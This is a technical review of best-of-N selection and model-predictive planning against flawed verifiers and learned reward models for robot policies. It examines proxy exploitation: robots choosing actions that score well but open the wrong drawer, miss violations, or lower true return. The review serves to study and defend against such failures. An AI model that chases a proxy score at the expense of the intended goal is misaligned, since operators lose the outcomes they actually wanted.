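When G and the verifier's error have equal variances, half of any rise in the score is real. The top-scoring of five candidates scores about 1.6 standard deviations of G above the average, but is only about 0.8 above it in true quality. For 75 candidates, the figures are about 3.4 and 1.7. The verifier overstates the improvement, but more candidates still help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses this formula to argue that errors of this kind alone can't explain the decline in quality seen in language models.

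Heavier-tailed errors can do more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, the score and the true value correlate negatively among the top scores. The highest scores then mostly reflect extreme errors, and average quality can fall as N grows.

Even so, independent errors can't make best-of-N worse on average than a random draw at a single decision, because for any given error, a better candidate is at least as likely to be chosen as a worse one. Best-of-N can do worse than random choice only if the verifier's errors tend to be higher for worse actions. This seems to have happened when Nakamoto and colleagues tested V-GPS with an IQL critic, since success on the eggplant task fell below that of random choice.

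This kind of loss can arise in Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal case, where selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. The verifier may have learned a rule that works only for ordinary actions, or the relationship itself may change. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. Each best-of-N candidate is an ordinary draw from the policy, but the winner among 75 comes from the top one or two per cent of scores, where the verifier may have had few training examples.

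Suppose 2% of a policy's chunks would ram the cabinet and have a true value of 0, but the verifier scores them 1.0. The others are all worth 0.60, with the same noise as before. The robot executes a ramming chunk in 2% of decisions with one candidate, about 10% with five and 78% with 75. The average true value falls from 0.59 to 0.54 and then to 0.13, while the proxy score rises, as it did when all the chunks were good.

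Bakshi and Bose give an exact condition for when stronger selection helps. In soft best-of-N, the weight wᵢ of candidate i is proportional to exp(ηRᵢ), where Rᵢ is its score and a larger η means sharper selection. As η increases, each weight changes at the rate wᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄), where R̄ is the weighted average score. The average true value therefore changes at the rate

Σ wᵢGᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄) = Cov(G, R)

with the covariance taken under the current weights. Sharper selection helps as long as the scores and true values correlate positively among the candidates it already favours. The same argument works for ordinary best-of-N, with log F(a) in place of the score, if we treat N as continuous. A verifier can thus rank ordinary candidates well and still do harm at large N if it ranks the top few badly.

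In Manheim and Garrabrant's causal case, an intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, a verifier might learn that fast approaches usually succeed because skilled operators move quickly. Choosing the fastest chunk would then make the robot move faster without making it more skilled.

The adversarial case requires an agent whose goals differ from those of the person who chose the measure, while the regressional and extremal cases require only selection pressure.

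### Whether exploitation needs an agent

One view is that an imitation policy with fixed weights can't exploit anything. It receives no score, proposes the same distribution of actions in a given situation whether or not a verifier is attached, and doesn't get better at fooling the verifier over time. On this view, the problem is a measurement error in the verifier, and calling it "reward hacking" wrongly implies intent.

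The other view is that the policy and the selector should be judged as one system, because together they determine what the robot does. Bakshi and Bose take this position when they describe a robot that plans against a learned reward as an optimiser aimed at a proxy. Skalse and colleagues' definition also doesn't require a learner with a goal. They use "optimising" to mean running any search that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy reward, which includes increasing N. In one of their examples, artificial evolution was supposed to produce an oscillator but instead produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. The evolutionary process selected circuits that scored well, although no individual circuit was optimising its own score.

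The first view is right about intent. In practice, this means an engineer can restore the robot's original behaviour by removing the verifier, which would not work after reinforcement training against the same score. The exception is a system that uses its selected episodes as new demonstrations, since the next policy could then learn the verifier's mistakes.

The second view is more useful for testing, however, because a safety test of the policy at N = 1 doesn't show how the robot will behave at N = 75. Testing the verifier separately isn't enough either, because the harm depends on which actions the policy proposes.

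### A verifier that cannot tell two drawers apart

Luo and colleagues found that Robometer, a model that scores robot videos against an instruction, recognises the task of opening a drawer but not which drawer the instruction means. A hypothetical best-of-N system with this fault is instructed to open the middle drawer. If its candidates at one decisive moment split in the same proportions as its policy's attempts, 17.2% would lead to the middle drawer, 14.1% would lead to the upper drawer, and the rest would open neither.

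The table shows how often the robot would open each drawer with each of three verifiers. The first is accurate and scores all failures equally. The second gives both drawers the same high score and everything else a low one. The third always ranks the upper drawer slightly above the middle one. When candidates tie for the highest score, the robot picks one of them at random.

| Verifier | Drawer opened | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 75 |
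|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Middle | 17% | 61% | 100% |
| Accurate | Upper | 14% | 7% | 0% |
| Scores both drawers equally | Middle | 17% | 47% | 55% |
| Scores both drawers equally | Upper | 14% | 38% | 45% |
| Slightly prefers the upper drawer | Middle | 17% | 31% | 0% |
| Slightly prefers the upper drawer | Upper | 14% | 53% | 100% |

With the verifier that scores both drawers equally, success rises at every step, so the robot's behavior doesn't fit Laidlaw and colleagues' definition or Khattar and colleagues' clearest case. But the robot also opens the wrong drawer about three times as often at N = 75 as at N = 1, which Khattar and colleagues' broader wording does cover. If opening either drawer earns a proxy score of 1, the gap between proxy score and success grows from 14 to 45 percentage points. Luo and colleagues saw a similar rise in both success and a wrong outcome when they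 trained a policy's weights against Robometer. They explain that an outcome becomes more frequent when it scores above the outcomes it competes with, even if success scores just as high.

The wrong movements come from the policy, which proposes the upper drawer 14% of the time at every N. Because that rate stays the same, the policy alone can't explain the increase to 45%. The verifier alone can't explain it either. If the policy never proposed the upper drawer, the same verifier would raise success almost to 100% at N = 75, even though it can't tell the drawers apart.

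## Best-of-N with a flawed verifier on a vision-language-action policy

In November 2026, Khattar and colleagues ran an experiment on a VLA model that was comparable to the hypothetical two-drawer example. They raised the number of candidates from 1 to 75 while a simulator with deliberate errors chose among them. Averaged over 60 tasks, the robot did slightly better with the flawed verifiers than with no selection, but it lost most of the safety improvement that an accurate verifier gave. On some groups of tasks, its results got worse as the number of candidates increased.

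### Tasks that a robot can complete unsafely

The tasks come from *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark. Each task has a goal and a set of constraints, which the simulator checks at every step. In one scene, neither the arm nor a bowl may touch a perfume bottle, and the gripper must not press too hard on a simulated human hand.

Khattar and colleagues used four groups of tasks: gripping an object by a safe part, interacting with a person, avoiding clutter on a table, and steering around a hand holding an object in the air. Each group has five tasks at each of three difficulty levels, L0 to L2. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 19,664 demonstrations of L0 and L1 tasks and kept L2 for testing, with changes such as unfamiliar obstacles and reworded instructions. A motion planner generated the demonstrations from a few hand-picked poses, and people removed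 any that broke a constraint. The policy's unsafe actions therefore probably come from imperfect imitation rather than unsafe demonstrations.

Khattar and colleagues ran this fine-tuned model ten times on each task for each verifier and each number of candidates (1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 75). An episode could continue after a constraint violation, but it counted as a safe completion only if the robot reached the goal without any violations. Cui and colleagues' own results for π0.5 on these tasks average about 64%, compared with 43.8% here without selection. The limit of 200 control steps may explain part of the difference.

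### How the simulator scores a candidate

The verifier is the physics simulator MuJoCo, and its score R is the average of the safety score S and the task score T over the next five control steps. T measures progress towards the first goal condition that the robot hasn't yet met. If the robot isn't holding the object at the start, the main part of T is

D = A + 2g + L + hM + 3p

A is how much closer the gripper gets to the object, divided by 8 cm. L is how far the object rises, divided by 5 cm, and M is how much closer the object gets to its goal, divided by 10 cm. The verifier limits A and M to between −1 and 1, and L to between 0 and 1. The other terms are 1 or 0: g for a new grasp, h for holding the object at the end of the prediction, and p for meeting the goal condition. If the robot already holds the object, D = 2M + L + 3p. The verifier then adds the simulator's task reward and a bonus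 of 1 for completing the task, divides the sum by 5, and limits the result to between −1 and 1.

A new grasp adds 0.20 to R, moving the gripper 4 cm closer adds 0.05, and each predicted violation subtracts 0.10.

Khattar and colleagues compared this verifier with three flawed versions. One adds random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. The other two change settings such as motor strength, friction and object mass, so that the simulated arm responds too weakly in one and too strongly in the other to the same commands. The robot always moves in the unaltered simulator, so the errors affect only which candidate it executes.

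The position noise is very large compared with the distances in the formula. If the noise applies only to positions after the five steps, an object lying untouched on the table appears to rise by at least 5 cm, enough for the full lift score, in about 31% of candidates. Full scores for approach and lift together contribute 0.20 to the predicted reward, and at least one of 75 candidates will usually come close to that by chance. The results at N = 75 fit this explanation. The selected actions had an average predicted reward of 0.190 but an average clean reward, from the unaltered simulator, of only 0.020.

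### Results over all 60 tasks

| Verifier | N | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Position noise | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Under-responsive arm | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Over-responsive arm | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Three flawed verifiers together | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

The flawed verifiers kept about half of the gain in safe completion (3.2 of 6.0 percentage points) but only about a fifth of the reduction in violations (1.2 of 5.8 points). This loss of safety is the best-supported result in the paper. Each single verifier's figures come from 600 episodes, and the difference between violation rates of 4.5% and 9.1% is about four standard errors if the episodes are independent. It is much less certain that the flawed verifiers improve on no selection, since both differences are small enough to be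 due to chance.

With position noise in the verifier, the robot performed almost the same as it did without selection, roughly as expected when independent errors are large enough to make the choice nearly random. The verifier's two errors about the arm's response are more systematic because they distort the predicted effect of every command in a similar way. They inflated the predicted reward by only about 0.006 and 0.005 on average, yet the over-responsive verifier led to nearly as many violations as the noisy one. Khattar and colleagues warn against comparing this inflation across error types, because scores vary much more under position noise.

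With the perfect verifier, safe completion reached about 50% at five candidates and hardly changed as the number rose to 75.

### Where more candidates made results worse

The averages hide some large declines. Each human-safety or obstacle figure in this table comes from 50 episodes, and each single-task figure from ten.

| Tasks | Verifier error | N | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
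|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human safety, L2 | Over-responsive arm | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Obstacle avoidance, L0 | Over-responsive arm | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Soda handover | Position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Banana placement | Under-responsive arm | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |
| Frying pan placement | Position noise | 5 → 75 | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Khattar and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these examples after seeing the results, which matters a great deal with samples this small. In the soda example, successes fell from five to one. If a task had a constant 50% success rate, two sets of ten episodes would show a drop of at least four successes about 6% of the time. For any two values of N, 60 tasks and three verifier errors give 180 comparisons, so up to about ten such drops could appear by chance. The true number would be lower, because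 the robot nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on some tasks.

A later extension of the over-responsive comparison used 18 repetitions per task. On the human-safety tasks, safe completion again fell, from 77% with 30 candidates to 64% with 75, while violations rose from 13% to 20%. With the perfect verifier, safe completion stayed above 80%. The 18 repetitions appear to include the original ten. If so, safe completion in the 40 new episodes fell from about 70% to 58%, the same size of drop as before, which makes this the best-supported of the reversals. On the obstacle-avoidance tasks, the pattern was weaker in the larger sample, and even in the original runs performance had partly recovered by 75 candidates.

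However, these two groups are not clear examples of proxy exploitation, because the average predicted reward also fell between 30 and 75 candidates. The robot didn't get a better score for worse behaviour. Adding candidates in a given state can't lower the best score, so the robot must have made many decisions in less promising states. An earlier bad choice could have led it there, but we can't tell from the averages whether one did.

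The examples with position noise fit the definition better. On the frying pan task, the predicted reward rose from 0.119 to 0.196 as N went from 5 to 75, while the clean reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The perfect verifier reached 100% safe completion on this task, so the policy proposed good actions but the noisy verifier failed to pick them. Safe completion with the noisy verifier was near zero throughout, so it didn't improve before declining. On the L0 obstacle tasks, also with position noise, the predicted reward rose from 0.182 to 0.202 as N went from 30 to 75, while safe completion fell from 16 to 10 of 50 episodes. The clean reward fell only slightly, from 0.0229 to 0.0217.

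Other curves with position noise went up and down. Safe completion on the L2 human-safety tasks was 56% with five candidates, 48% with 30 and 56% again with 75.

### Violations that the verifier did not predict

Khattar and colleagues also examined individual decisions in the L0 and L1 tasks, with 400 episodes for each combination of verifier error and number of candidates. They counted the unsafe choices whose violations the verifier had not predicted.

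For position noise, they saved all 75 candidates at every decision, then repeated the selection using only the first 5, 10, 30 or 50. They used safety-first selection, a stricter rule that discards every candidate with a predicted violation and picks the one with the highest task score from the rest. Missed unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with all 75. The states and saved candidates were the same each time, so differences between episodes can't explain the increase. This is better evidence of exploitation than the reversals. The rate is still low, since 400 episodes contain at most 16,000 decisions and 161 is about 1% of that.

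Some of the increase may come from decisions at which the robot would have stopped if it had fewer candidates. With five candidates, the verifier predicted a violation for every candidate at 268 decisions, so the rule selected nothing and Khattar and colleagues excluded those decisions from the count. With 50 or more, the verifier always predicted that at least one candidate was safe. They don't report how many of the extra missed choices occurred at those 268 decisions, and they didn't test whether stopping there would have been safe.

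The tests of the two errors in the arm's response used separate episodes at each N and the ordinary weighted score. As N increased, the number of missed choices rose from 17 to 50 with the under-responsive verifier and from 16 to 42 with the over-responsive one. The robot may have reached different states at different values of N, so this comparison is less controlled, but the number of decisions varied by less than 1%.

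Filtering on predicted violations cannot remove these choices. An unsafe action that the verifier misses has S = 0, so its total score is ½T. If it wins under the weighted score, it must have the highest T among the candidates the verifier predicts to be safe, so safety-first selection would choose it too. Khattar and colleagues conclude that no rule based on the verifier's predictions can filter out such actions. This is true of rules that use only the predicted number of violations. If the verifier also predicted the clearance between the arm and an obstacle, a rule could require a minimum clearance, which might exclude some of these actions.

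The increase in missed choices is compatible with the small fall in overall violations. As N grows, the violations that the verifier predicts correctly become less common because there are more alternatives to choose from. The violations it can't predict remain, and selection for task progress may favour them, because a direct route to the goal can pass close to an obstacle or a hand. Better predictions of progress would not by themselves solve that problem.

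### Artificial errors and learned ones

Khattar and colleagues added the errors themselves and kept the policy, tasks and scoring rule the same, so they can attribute the difference between the perfect and flawed verifiers to those errors. But real verifiers may fail differently. Few cameras would misplace every object by 10 cm at random, with a fresh error for each candidate. A learned verifier is more likely to make similar errors for similar actions.

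Prediction errors also arise when no one adds them deliberately. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied planners that use a learned model to predict the images an action sequence would produce, then measure how far the prediction is from an image of the goal. On Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, this measure ranked a success above a failure with probability 0.94 when applied to the real outcomes, but only 0.54, barely better than chance, when applied to the model's predictions of those outcomes. As in the LIBERO-Safety experiments, the problem was the predictions rather than the scoring rule. Jia and colleagues also found that a search four times as large improved real outcomes only where most failures came from not having tried a good action. Their planners refine action sequences over many rounds rather than sampling from a VLA model, so the numbers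 don't transfer to best-of-N on a VLA.

A faulty scoring rule can still help on average. Park and colleagues used Robometer, which has trouble telling two drawers apart, to score simulated videos of what each candidate action from π0.5 would do. With 16 candidates, success on 18 household tasks rose from 43.1% without selection to 50.1%, compared with 44.1% for a random choice. They report this result only for 16 candidates and don't report wrong-object failures, which may have increased.

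LIBERO-Safety is a limited model of real danger because, as Cui and colleagues note, it can't fully reproduce real contact forces, hardware delays or unpredictable human behaviour. Khattar and colleagues tested only one policy and no learned verifier. They leave other policies, learned verifiers and real robots to future work.

### Studies that found no decline

Few other studies have tested enough candidates to look for a reversal. Wan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that research on how far a robot policy can be optimised against a learned verifier was "largely undeveloped". Several papers on new selection methods test different numbers of candidates, and most report that success rises and then levels off.

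In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a learned critic chose among 2 to 32 candidates on four simulated tasks. Average success was highest with 32 candidates, but only slightly higher than with 8 or 16. *Do What You Say* (2025) used a vision-language model to check candidates against the policy's own written plan. Success rose with diminishing returns as the number of candidates increased from one to ten. The total increase was 15% on tasks that combined several skills.

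Park and colleagues compared five selection methods on LIBERO-Long, using both π0 and π0.5 and between 4 and 32 candidates. Success was highest with 32 candidates in nine of the ten combinations of method and policy. The exception was π0 with a method that picks the candidate most similar to the others. That method has no measure of success to exploit. Its success rate fell from 84.5% with eight candidates to 82.3% with 32, compared with 83.5% without selection, but differences of that size could be chance.

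The levelling off may be partly because extra candidates add few real alternatives. *Beyond Visual Quality* tested this with a model that generates actions together with images of their predicted results. The experiment reset a simulator to each of 48 moments, executed 16 candidates from each, and let the same policy finish every attempt. At 42 of the moments, all 16 attempts succeeded or all 16 failed, so the choice made no difference. Random selection succeeded in 68.9% of cases on average, and perfect selection in 79.2%. Selecting by the model's own value estimate succeeded in 66.7%, because it led to a failing candidate at all six moments where the choice mattered. Random selection would have found a success at about one of those six, so this doesn't show that the value estimate was harmful.

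Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies*, describe how fine-tuning concentrates a flow-matching policy around the most common demonstrated action, so a verifier may receive many nearly identical candidates. The π0.5 model in the LIBERO-Safety experiments is also a fine-tuned flow-matching policy, which might explain why giving the perfect verifier more than five candidates improved task completion so little.

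These flat curves are consistent with the reversals because they stop at 32 candidates or fewer, and the best-supported reversal lies between 30 and 75. By the formula for best-of-N, going from 30 to 75 candidates adds about 0.9 nats of KL divergence per decision, slightly more than going from one to five. V-GPS with its Cal-QL critic also declined only between 50 and 100 candidates, although MG-Select showed no decline up to 64. The curves also record only task success, so they would miss a rise in violations. In the banana task, the robot reached its goal in every episode at both 5 and 50 candidates, but the violation rate doubled.

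## Harder search around a cloned policy against learned scorers

Khattar and colleagues put the errors into their verifier by hand. In a November 2026 preprint, Bakshi and Bose tested verifiers whose errors came from training. The verifiers were reward models trained on comparisons of robot behaviour, made partly by people and partly by a program. Simulated robots used them to search for better actions close to those of a cloned policy. On four of the five main tasks, harder search lowered the true return (the total true reward over an episode). In the worst case, the return ended 76% below that of the cloned policy alone.

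### Searching around a cloned plan

The planner is model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which samples many plans, predicts how each would turn out, and averages them with more weight on the better ones. A simpler method, random shooting, executes only the best plan. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (Honda, 2025) explains that random shooting needs exponentially more samples as the number of control inputs grows. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which only one of ten actions is right at each step. With 1,000 random sequences, the chance of finding the right one is about 63% for three steps and one in ten million for ten. Search therefore needs a good starting point, which the cloned policy provides here.

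At each control step, the planner runs the cloned policy forward for 20 steps to get a plan. It makes 256 copies, adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every number in them, and clips the results to the permitted range. It then simulates each noisy plan and adds up the reward model's ratings to get a score Ĵ. Plan i receives the weight

pᵢ = exp(Ĵᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(Ĵⱼ/λ)

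and the robot executes the first action of the weighted average. The whole procedure repeats from the new state.

The temperature λ sets how hard the planner searches. Bakshi and Bose call λ = 3 gentle search and λ = 0.01 hard search. If two plans' scores differ by 1, the better one gets 1.4 times the weight of the other under gentle search and e¹⁰⁰ times under hard search, so hard search gives practically all the weight to the top plan. As λ goes to zero, MPPI becomes best-of-N over 20-step plans. The weights apply the exponential tilt from KL-penalised reinforcement learning to the noisy plans rather than to the policy itself.

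The noise hurts performance even without any search. Suppose the cloned policy commands a motor at its upper limit of 1. Clipping lowers every noisy command above 1 back to 1 but leaves those below it unchanged, so the 256 commands average about 0.80. This probably explains why giving every plan the same weight lowered the return on one task from the cloned policy's 412 to 233.

Averaging could also produce a poor plan when good plans take different routes, as with the mug in front of the drawer. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes a planner whose averaged output drifted from its best sample late in training, until the policy trained on its data outperformed it. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, the loss from averaging was small, at most 0.05 standard deviations of the plans' true returns on every task but one, where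 it was 0.15.

In the main experiments, the planner predicts with the same simulator the robot moves in, so its predictions are exact. Comparing a learned reward model with the true reward therefore isolates the damage from bad scores.

### Reward models trained on comparisons

The reward model, or scorer, is a small network that rates each step from the robot's observation and action. It learns from pairs of recorded segments. Its ratings are summed over each segment, and the Bradley–Terry model, which RoboMonkey also used, converts the two sums into the probability that one segment is preferred. For a tie, the target probability is ½, which pulls the two sums together.

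Two of the main tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, use simulated walkers. Crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs of segments for each, and their labels matched the true ranking on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. In the other main tasks, from Meta-World, an arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. For these, the cloned policy learned from ten scripted demonstrations, and the scorer's data also included 100 of that policy's attempts with varying amounts of noise. A program labelled up to 2,000 pairs per task, and its labels matched the true ranking on 86–88% of them.

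Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred pairs themselves, watching the two clips in each pair side by side in random order. They called 18% of the first 300 drawer pairs ties, and their choices on the rest matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time.

### Return under gentle and hard search

The table gives average true returns, with the number of successful runs in brackets for the arm.

| Task | Labels | Cloned policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scorer |
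|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,000 from crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper | 2,000 from crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer | 500 synthetic | 898 (10 of 10) | 707 (18 of 20) | 504 (11 of 20) | 1,090 (10 of 10) |
| Drawer | 300 human | 898 (10 of 10) | 851 (20 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 1,090 (10 of 10) |
| Plate | 500 synthetic | 1,111 (10 of 10) | 950 (20 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) | 1,139 (10 of 10) |

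The result was clearest with human labels. At every temperature of 0.1 or below, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the cloned policy alone opened it every time. Adding the other author's labels, which brought the total to 500, did not help. The fall from 707 to 504 with synthetic labels is less certain. It is about 2.4 standard errors, and the runs are not fully independent because they share five trained scorers.

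When the true reward was used as the score, hard search beat the cloned policy on both arm tasks in the table and more than doubled the policy's return on HalfCheetah, so hard search isn't harmful in itself on those tasks. On Hopper, however, return dropped from 575 with gentle search to 396 with hard search even with the true reward, because the hopper often fell over later than a 20-step plan could predict. Only part of the decline with the learned scorer on Hopper can therefore be due to the scorer.

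Search against a learned scorer also succeeded in some cases. On the window task, hard search raised the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels. Hard search also helped on the drawer task once the scorer had 2,000 synthetic labels, raising the return from 899 under gentle search to 948. On the plate task, the return still fell from 977 to 319 with the same number of labels. With labels on the same 300 plate pairs, hard search reached a return of 1,066 using human labels and 499 using synthetic ones, so human labels are not always worse.

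Within each task, the change in return followed the distance between the planner's weights and equal weights. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Bakshi and Bose fitted the curve

ΔJ = a·d − b·d²

which explained 79% to 99% of the variation. On the two walkers the return rose at first and peaked near d = 1.2 and d = 1.0, or about 1.4 and 1.0 nats per decision. On the drawer and the plate with 500 labels it fell from the start. For the drawer, the initial slope a turned positive at roughly 1,200 labels.

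Planning with a learned model of the robot's movement instead of the exact simulator gave the same pattern. Harder search with a learned scorer lowered the return from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer task, while harder search with a perfect scorer still raised it on both. The robot did worse with a scorer that used only camera images than with one that used the simulator's state, and opened the drawer in one of ten runs. But all the learned scorers were small networks, and most of the figures average only ten runs.

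### Two ways for the return to fall

On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the scorer's rating of the episodes the robot executed rose sharply as the true return fell, which is a clear case of proxy exploitation. In one recorded episode, the arm lifted into a part of the workspace that the training data never covered and stayed there because the scorer rated it highly. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal case.

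With human labels, and on the plate, the scorer's rating of the executed episodes also fell. Each plan scored well when chosen, but the robot carried out only its first action before planning again, and the executed episodes did not reach the predicted scores. With the human-label scorer, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the drawer handle. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimizer's curse repeated at every step, and they present both explanations as interpretations, not proven mechanisms.

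The drawer is a better example than the plate of a verifier choosing bad candidates. Over a drawer episode, the planner's weighting lowered the true 20-step returns of its plans by a total of 151 points with 500 synthetic labels and 373 points with human labels, compared with equal weighting. The perfect scorer raised them by 632 points. On the plate, the weighting favoured plans that really were better over 20 steps, and the loss came later.

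### Best-of-N over noisy actions

MPPI is a stronger optimiser than the selection methods that most VLA systems use, so Bakshi and Bose also tested plain best-of-N on single actions. The candidates were noisy copies of the cloned policy's action. A separate verifier, trained on synthetic comparisons of such perturbed actions, picked one to execute.

A single noisy action gave a return of 755 on the drawer and 878 on the plate. With a verifier trained on 500 pairs, choosing among 16 candidates lowered these returns to 530 and 375, and on the plate, choosing among four was already worse than taking a single noisy action. With a verifier trained on 2,000 pairs, selection beat a single noisy action on both tasks at every number of candidates tested. The losses with the 500-pair verifier occurred within the range of two to 16 candidates that many robot systems use, far below the 30 to 75 at which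 Khattar and colleagues saw their best-supported decline.

But noisy copies of a cloned action differ from a VLA model's samples in ways that matter here. Even a perfect verifier only brought the return back to that of the clean cloned action, 898 and 1,111, so selection could at best undo the added noise. A VLA model's samples may include a better grasp than its typical one, so selection could gain more. They may also be less likely than random perturbations to fall outside what the verifier has learned. The numbers of candidates at which performance fell here are therefore not a reliable guide for a VLA model.

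### Accuracy on recordings and on proposals

The usual check measures how often a scorer agrees with labels held out of its training, and it would not have made any of these failures obvious. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88. But when Bakshi and Bose took the 256 proposals at states along the cloned policy's path, the scores correlated with the true returns at only 0.07. If scores and returns are jointly normal, a scorer with that correlation orders about 52% of pairs of proposals correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

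A scorer can also do better on a planner's proposals than on recorded data. The Hopper scorer's correlation with the true reward was only 0.08 on individual steps of the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals, so a weak result on recordings does not rule out a useful scorer.

The correlation on the proposals, written ρ, sets the initial effect of search. Start with equal weights and let η = 1/λ rise slightly above zero. The average true return of the weighted plans then rises by about η · Cov(J, Ĵ), where J is a plan's true return, and the KL divergence d² is about ½η² · Var(Ĵ). Eliminating η gives

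gain ≈ √2 · ρ · sd(J) · d

At d = 0.5, a correlation of 0.07 raises true return by about 0.05 standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.66 raises it by about 0.47. This slope was within 6% of the measured slope in eleven of thirteen settings.

Selection also has to recover more than is lost by adding noise to create the proposals. Perturbing the cloned plan made it worse by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations in most settings, more than the learned scorers recovered. On the window task, the noise made it only 0.33 worse and selection recovered 0.7 to 1.0, which explains why search helped there.

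Proposals are harder to rank than recorded segments. Two recordings may show a competent attempt and a very noisy one, which are easy to tell apart. The 256 proposals at one state are variations on a single plan, so the scorer has to detect which small change helps. It must also do this in states that search has reached. In those states, the scorers ranked proposals even worse than along the cloned policy's path in every exploited setting except HalfCheetah.

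This also explains why the human labels failed despite producing the highest held-out accuracy (0.97). Bakshi and Bose retrained the scorer on variants of the same 300 drawer pairs. When they ordered every pair by true return, including the 55 that the person had called ties, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs. It did equally well when they removed 55 random pairs, but it never opened the drawer when they removed the 55 ties and kept the rest correctly ordered. Wrong labels and a shortage of pairs therefore can't explain the failure. The training data lacked the order of the close pairs, which most resemble the choices a planner faces, and the person couldn't judge that order by eye. Ten runs per variant is a small sample, but the difference between six successes and none is large.

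Research on language models has found similar gaps. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on ready-made pairs may mislead when the outputs being optimised differ from them, and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), one group of eight reward models had benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5, but their best-of-N results differed by at most 2.6 points. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that accuracy on a set of human preferences predicted the quality of trained models better than the other measures it compared. Accuracy is therefore informative when the test pairs resemble the outputs the reward model will score in use.

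*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) uses MPPI to find corrections to a cloned policy's plan, with a learned reward model and a learned world model. The system was trained with 256 samples, and its performance did not decline with eight times as many. This may be because the reward model kept training on the planner's own episodes, so its training data included the kind of behaviour it was scoring. The test may also be a mild one, because at a fixed temperature extra samples mostly make MPPI's weighted average more precise. Lowering the temperature makes the average favour high scores more strongly.

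### What a planner can guarantee

Bakshi and Bose also ask how hard a planner can safely search if it knows only the typical size of its scorer's errors. Take N plans at one state, and let wᵢ = N·pᵢ, so that wᵢ = 1 means an equal share of the weight. The distance the planner has moved from equal weights is

s = √( (1/N) · Σ (wᵢ − 1)² )

which is the square root of the chi-squared divergence. It is zero without search and √(N − 1) when one plan takes all the weight. Let σₑ be the standard deviation, across the plans, of the scorer's error Ĵ − J, with J expressed in the scorer's units. Let Δ̂ be the gain in average score from the weighting, and Δ the gain in average true return. Lemma 1 states that

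|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ σₑ · s

The bound holds because Δ̂ − Δ is the average over the plans of (wᵢ − 1)(eᵢ − ē), where eᵢ is the error on plan i and ē is the mean error, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that average is at most s · σₑ. The bound is tight because the two sides are equal when the scorer overrates each plan in proportion to its extra weight.

If σₑ is at most some known σ, the planner can therefore guarantee a true gain of Δ̂ − σ·s and no more. Theorem 1 finds the weights that maximise this guarantee:

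- If σ ≥ sd(Ĵ), where sd(Ĵ) is the standard deviation of the scores, no weighting guarantees a gain, and the best choice is not to search.
- If σ < sd(Ĵ), the best weights are wᵢ = max(0, (Ĵᵢ − c)/λ), with c chosen so that they average 1 and λ chosen so that λ·s = σ.

These weights rise linearly with the score instead of exponentially, and plans that score below c get zero weight. They come from *Variational Inference MPC using Tsallis Divergence* (Wang, So and colleagues, 2021), which derives a family of planners that includes ordinary MPPI as a special case.

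Suppose four plans score 8, 6, 4 and 2, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. Executing the top plan has a predicted gain of 3 over the mean and moves a distance of √3. If σ = 1, the guaranteed gain is 3 − 1.73 = 1.27, nearly as much as with the best possible weights. If σ = 2, it is 3 − 3.46 = −0.46. In that worst case, the scorer overrates the top plan by 3.46 and underrates the others by 1.15 each. The true returns are then 4.54, 7.15, 5.15 and 3.15, so the top-scoring plan is worse than the average of 5.

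With σ = 2, the theorem instead gives the plans 54%, 33%, 13% and 0% of the weight. The promised gain is only 1.82, but the distance moved is 0.82, so the guaranteed gain is 1.82 − 1.63, or about 0.18. With σ = 2.5, which is above the threshold of 2.24, the planner should keep the weights equal.

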